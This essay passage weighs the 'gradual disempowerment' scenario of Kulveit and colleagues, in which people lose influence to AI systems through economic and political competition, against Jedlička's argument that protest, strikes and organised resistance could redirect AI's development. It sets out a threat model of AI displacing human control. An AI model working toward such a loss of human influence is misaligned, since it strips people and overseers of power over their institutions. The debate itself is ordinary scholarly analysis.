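*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites widely used figures from the V-Dem research project, in which the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 52% in 2016 (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion) to 28% in 2024 (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion). Most of the change came from India, a country of 1.4 billion people that V-Dem stopped classifying as a democracy during those years. Much of the decline also came before AI assistants were in wide use. The figures don't distinguish between voters losing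 power to political leaders and losing it to AI.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that societies would slide quietly into such a condition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and others with similar scenarios, describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, the scenarios treat people as onlookers and leave out the social mechanisms that could counteract it, such as protest, party conflict and organised resistance.

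Jedlička points out that new machinery has provoked revolts before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already held hunger strikes and tried to sabotage training data, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over its use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička expects other people to defend AI because their jobs or companions depend on it, so the conflict could be between groups of people. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

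Predictions can also change what they predict. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expecting an AI takeover could instead lead people to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This might happen before anyone builds such a system.

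The criticism is fair about emphasis, but it goes too far in claiming that the mechanism is missing. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argue that competition would defeat many attempts. A country can restrict AI, but they fear that the strongest economies would then be those whose people had the least influence. They also explain why protest might become less effective. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolutions often succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot, but automation would make employers less dependent on workers and governments less dependent on soldiers.

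Defenders of the scenario can add that the machine-breakers lost. Jedlička himself says that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect, that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before any upheaval. He doesn't claim to offer a complete predictive model.

But the defenders' reply relies on leverage that people haven't lost yet. Employers in 2026 still need most of their workers, and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. If people resist early enough, they could bring about laws that bind all competitors. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will organise before automation makes their cooperation unnecessary.

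The screenwriters' 2023 strike won contractual limits on how studios may use AI, and whether those limits last is a small test. If studios outside the agreement make cheaper films with AI, take the audience, and force the writers to give up the limits, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. If the limits survive several rounds of bargaining and other professions win similar ones, that would strengthen Jedlička's case.
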